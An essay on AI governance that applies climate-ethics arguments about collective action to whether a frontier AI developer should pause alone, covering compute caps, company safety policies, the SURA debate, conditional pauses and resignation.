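
Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting capability research to 15% of each company's computing. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay explosive AI self-improvement by a year. Companies could use the freed chips to serve customers. In an illustration with a slightly looser limit, the share of computing used for customers rises from 19% to 51%. That should reduce leakage, because the companies would keep their revenue and their customers would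 have less reason to switch to a developer outside the agreement.

A worldwide agreement would have to go further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one that halts dangerous advances but preserves access to today's AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments would enforce a halt. They would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, let other countries verify their compliance, and restrict research that could undermine the halt. Climate treaties have never had to restrict research in this way, because knowing how to mine coal doesn't produce emissions.

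### No equivalent of the tonne

All these remedies need a unit of measurement. Carbon policy uses the tonne of emissions. Inspectors can calculate a factory's tonnes from the fuel it burns, add them up across countries, and charge a single price for them because every tonne does the same harm. AI has several candidate units, but each lacks at least one of these properties.

Capability scores are the most direct measure of progress. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scores 154 on the index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with an uncertainty range of about 152 to 158. But two models with the same score can differ greatly in how safely they behave and how well their developers guard them, and adding two companies' scores doesn't produce a meaningful total.

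Computing is easier to add up. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one AI chip running for an hour. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that enforcing almost any limit on AI research requires auditors to verify how companies use their chips, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. In the full version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

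Auditors would still have to decide which computing counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, say that the boundary of capability research is too fuzzy to classify all work perfectly, and would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. As methods become more efficient, developers can also achieve more with each GPU-hour, so a fixed limit on GPU-hours would allow more and more progress.

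Lifland and colleagues consider limits on computing and capability "imperfect proxies" for risk, which is the quantity that matters. Under their preferred rule, independent assessors would estimate the risk each company poses, with a limit of, say, 1% a month on the chance of an existential catastrophe. They admit that such estimates are subjective, which makes the rule easier for an incompetent or malicious government to abuse.

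The choice of unit can determine whether restraint appears to work. If a developer gives up 100,000 GPU-hours of capability research and its rivals add 60,000, an auditor will find a leakage rate of 60%. But if the rivals' research is twice as dangerous per GPU-hour, the leakage rate for risk is 120%, which means the restraint increased total risk. No auditor can measure how much more dangerous the rivals' research is.

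## Do the arguments from climate ethics settle whether a developer should stop alone?

The arguments from climate ethics settle part of the question. A frontier developer can't argue that its contribution is too small to matter, because it is one of only a few, and it has a strong reason to seek a joint slowdown. But some AI companies and their defenders now claim that stopping would make everyone less safe, and philosophers of climate change have had little reason to consider a polluter who thinks this.

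### What the companies have said

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. One company could pause immediately, but they think this would achieve much less than a joint pause, because it "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they want. They expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A joint pause would require several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop, and a way to check that each had done so. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead.

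OpenAI took a different position that week, saying that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In their July statement, the employees asked the US government to support joint pacing. According to The AI Daily Brief, Amodei signed it, and one of the main criticisms was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. American companies and policymakers also feared that slowing down alone would give China the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

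In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing doesn't mean halting model training.

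Amodei goes further in rejecting a halt in his second essay, published on 30 November. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. This concession is important because a company that thought replacement was a complete excuse could keep building even then, since its rivals would too.

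Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei proposed slowing the race when Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's speed could help the leader stay ahead. This is a good reason to let someone other than the companies set the limit, but it doesn't show that a limit would be a mistake.

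### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have made their safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". However, earlier versions of the policy had already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change.

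The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, it thinks developers should make a strong argument that even teams backed by powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic's own plan for such AI is to complete ambitious research projects on security, monitor its internal AI development closely and publish the results. It promises to follow its recommendations for the industry only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

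OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 and still described it in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to severe risks (OpenAI, 2026). When the framework was published, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line saying that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective".

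These clauses are hard to defend as fair. Even Murphy, who denies that countries must do more when others fail to do their share, expects each to do its own. Anthropic's industry list is roughly what it considers every developer's share, but the company doesn't promise to do that much alone. Its defence is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Its defence is a version of the replacement argument in which the replacement is more dangerous.

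OpenAI's clause makes more sense for some dangers than for others. If a rival has already released a model that will help anyone build a weapon, attackers can use that model, and looser safeguards at OpenAI may add little to the danger. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI any less likely to lose control of its own model, so relaxing precautions against that would add a second danger to the one the rival created.

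If every company had such a clause, one reckless competitor could also lower the standard for all of them. Suppose five companies have safeguards rated 90 out of 100, and a sixth releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 40. The five could each drop to 50 and still be more protective than the sixth. Each might sincerely judge that its own change barely affected the overall risk. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in the Urgenda case because nearly every government could have used it.

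### The case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, started the autumn dispute with a post called "Against SURA". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition of SURA as "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", with no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. As Alexander describes it, SURA requires companies worried about AI safety to stop, their worried employees to resign, and worried countries to ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever they expect others to do.

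Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, so he also wants to protect a fallback, Plan C, in which the more safety-minded companies build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become extremely dangerous, they pause together and use their lead to make it safe, then release it just before less careful companies catch up. Alexander argues that SURA would ruin Plan C because the plan relies on the companies most willing to stop.

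The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that precautions are expensive, so companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (An AI company sponsored the post, though Decker says this didn't affect his views.)

A developer following Plan C is like an oil company that keeps pumping and promises to spend the profits on cheaper ways to cut emissions. The plan works only if the careful companies have a lead and use it. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had about equally good models in October, so none had an obvious lead. When the time comes to pause, a less careful rival will still be close behind, so the careful companies will have the same reason to continue as they do now, with more money at stake.

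Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that Plan A may well fail, so what happens afterwards matters. But he argues that calls to stop don't obviously harm Plan C, and he expects reasonable ones to help it. He also puts the burden of proof on the companies, writing that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to keep going. That seems right, but Alexander thinks he has given such a reason, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

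### Working for an agreement

Anthropic's policy is close to Johnson's view that a herder need not hold back alone but must work for an agreement. Anthropic says it will promote its industry recommendations by setting an example, solving technical problems and lobbying, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Embedded evaluators are a sensible part of this work because they could give rivals the assurance about each other that the herders lack.

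The analogy is weaker on size, because Johnson excludes anyone big enough to damage the commons alone, and a frontier developer may well be that big. Its restraint could also achieve something without an agreement, as one lab's does in Gan's model, though the model leaves out the customers and researchers the lab might lose. A developer that wants to use Johnson's argument therefore has to show that rivals would undo most of its restraint, not just that they haven't agreed to join in.

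Researchers at the AI Futures Project have also worked on joint restraint. Larsen and Dean's cap on capability research would apply to every participating company, so none would fall behind the other participants by complying. Lifland and colleagues expect that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, which is relevant to the third part of SURA. If they are right, a country that restrained its own companies would lose less of its lead than Alexander's argument suggests.

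A developer that stops while the others race does more than its share of any joint slowdown. But it can't take up the slack as a country can by cutting emissions further, because it has nothing left to cut. Its rivals' models are as dangerous as before, and it can only help to make them safer. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that a company dropping out of the race could put more of its resources into safety research for everyone to use.

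### A pause that can end

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander chose too easy a target. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a conditional pause, in which a company stops training frontier models but resumes if this doesn't lead others to pause. During the pause, its researchers work on safety and products. The company decides what the pause covers, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with its rivals. Moving staff to products should reduce capability leakage, since the company would keep more of its customers and researchers.

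An example from Carlsmith shows why the condition matters. Two countries are racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country wins, 60% if the second wins, and 10% if neither rushes. The first country has good reason to race if the second is racing. But if the second is going slowly, rushing ahead would add 40 percentage points to the risk, so the first may well prefer to go slowly too. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone, so each should hunt the stag if the other will.

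Suppose the first country would certainly win if it raced, and cares only about extinction. It doesn't know whether the second would slow down if it stopped, so let q be the chance that it would. If the first country stops for good, the risk in percentage points is

10q + 60(1 − q) = 60 − 50q

This is below 50 if q is more than 20%. Now suppose it stops on condition that the second follows. If the second doesn't, the first resumes racing, with its chance of winning reduced from 100% to 90%. The risk after a failed pause is then 51%, and the overall risk is

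10q + 51(1 − q) = 51 − 41q

This is below 50 if q is more than about 2.4%. So a conditional pause can be worth trying even if it will almost certainly fail, as long as failure does little harm. If the pause eliminated the country's whole chance of winning, q would again have to be above 20%.

A conditional pause like the one in Irving's plan, where one company stops first, also avoids much of Hoel's problem with unconditional cuts, because a rival that wants the pause to last has to do something in return. Anthropic's June pledge is more like the EU's conditional offer, made before the Copenhagen summit, to cut emissions by 30%. That cut never took effect. If every company promises to stop once the others have, they can all keep their promises without any of them stopping.

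Irving concedes that a conditional pause may be harder to arrange than it sounds. The company would have to judge whether its rivals were following, and the evidence would be ambiguous. A rival that delayed its next model by two months might be joining the pause or fixing a fault. Companies don't usually make big decisions on such evidence. And a rival that knew when the pause would end could just wait until then.

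### Could a pause persuade others?

Hourdequin objected that Johnson treats other people's behaviour as fixed, and the same objection applies to Anthropic's claim that a lone pause would mainly change who leads. The LessWrong post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* imagines Anthropic stopping capability research for three months, putting all its resources into safety and letting outsiders check. It argues that this would put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have said things like "if the others stop, we would stop too". *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* imagines how the world would react to such a pause and predicts a huge impact.

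The main evidence is that after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, Claudia Plattner, called for a German AI safety institute. The first post had described this as unlikely. But Mythos had a specific ability that Anthropic could show to officials and that they could understand. One commenter on the post doubts that a pause over vaguer fears would send the same signal, especially if Anthropic resumed three months later without much progress. Another thinks Anthropic can pause convincingly only once, and should wait until more researchers at other companies are worried.

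These objections are mostly about timing, and they don't show that a pause would have no influence. A company that gives up revenue is more persuasive than one that publishes an essay, just as a campaigner who gives up flying is more persuasive than one who only tells others to. Hedberg argues that Al Gore may fly to give climate talks, and Anthropic's defenders could make a similar argument for staying at the frontier, because a leading company has more influence over governments and rivals. But Gore's flights add almost nothing to climate change, while a frontier company's models could be a large part of the danger it warns about.

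### Resigning

The smallness and replacement arguments are more plausible for a single employee, who may be one of thousands and whom a well-known AI company can usually replace. Even so, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced in September that he was leaving rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that might be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

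Coxon's reason is close to Vance's principle about joining a group that is doing severe harm. The principle has more force for someone who trains more capable models than for someone who tests whether they are safe, because the tester is trying to prevent the harm. Under SURA, as Alexander defines it, both should resign. But if the tester resigns and the successor is less careful, everyone could end up less safe, as in Williams's story of George, the chemist whose rival would pursue weapons research with more zeal.

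George's refusal would have been private, however, while Coxon's resignation made the news. Mowshowitz thinks people who leave the major labs and raise the alarm clearly have an effect. But an employee can resign as a public warning only once, while someone who stays can keep arguing inside the company. Whether leaving or staying does more good probably depends on the person's job and how many people would listen.

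### When both sides think they are the good guys

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the reasoning behind Plan C amounts to the same as an openly nationalist race for AI. In both, people decide that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they had better build it first. Buterin appeals to the golden rule, Kant, and Alexander's own earlier writing for the principle that we should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

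Sinnott-Armstrong rejected a similar test for the Sunday drive because it would also make it wrong to choose not to have children. That choice is harmless because most people don't make it. But several AI companies seem to believe they are more careful than their rivals, and if each races for that reason, together they create the race they all fear. Buterin's test is therefore more useful here than the similar test was for the drive.

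Alexander answered that he favours agreement too, but when bargaining fails, the better side shouldn't surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. Alexander wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He also supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and wouldn't want their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win.

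These examples show that withdrawing can let someone worse win. But Ukraine does not risk killing everyone by defending itself. A country can also keep nuclear weapons as a deterrent for decades without using them, whereas much of the danger from superintelligence comes from building it at all.

Pace gives examples in which the better side creates the same kind of danger as the worse one. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, so a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too, and most people would say it should arrest them. But that government can stop both groups, while a developer deciding whether to drop out can't count on anyone to stop its rivals.

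### Is it permissible to build because you are safer?

Unlike a Sunday driver, a safety-minded developer can claim that someone more dangerous would take its place if it stopped. If that is true, the usual objections to imposing risk are harder to apply. Suppose that only the first superintelligence matters and that, as in Carlsmith's example, the risk is 50% if the more careful country builds it and 60% if its rival does. If the more careful country wins the race, everyone is 10 percentage points less likely to die than if it had dropped out, so nobody can complain that its decision to build left them in more danger.

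Someone could object that nobody may take a 50% chance of killing everyone, whatever others would do, just as nobody may accept a contract to kill. But a hired killer intends the death, and a developer doesn't. And if abstaining raises the risk to 60%, anyone who insists on abstaining has to explain to everyone else why they should bear the extra 10 percentage points of risk. Higher stakes strengthen both arguments, since they make it worse to impose the risk and to let it grow.

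The defence works only if the developer wins and its victory stops the rival's system from doing harm. If both sides build and either system could cause the disaster independently, the risk is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 80%. If the more careful side dropped out, the risk would fall to 60%, so by building it adds to the danger. Carlsmith makes the same point about two countries whose attempts to make AI safe could fail separately. Each may then have reason to go slowly even if the other doesn't.

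Amodei's case for Anthropic's strategy relies on making rivals more careful. He says the strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. If the dangers from different developers add up, Anthropic has to reduce the risk from its rivals by more than its own models add. With the risks in Carlsmith's example, a developer would have to reduce its rival's risk from 60% to below 20% to offset its own 50%. If its own risk were 5% and its rival's 20%, it would only have to reduce the rival's to below about 16%. The case for staying in the race is much stronger for a developer whose own models are very safe than for one whose models are only safer than its rivals'.
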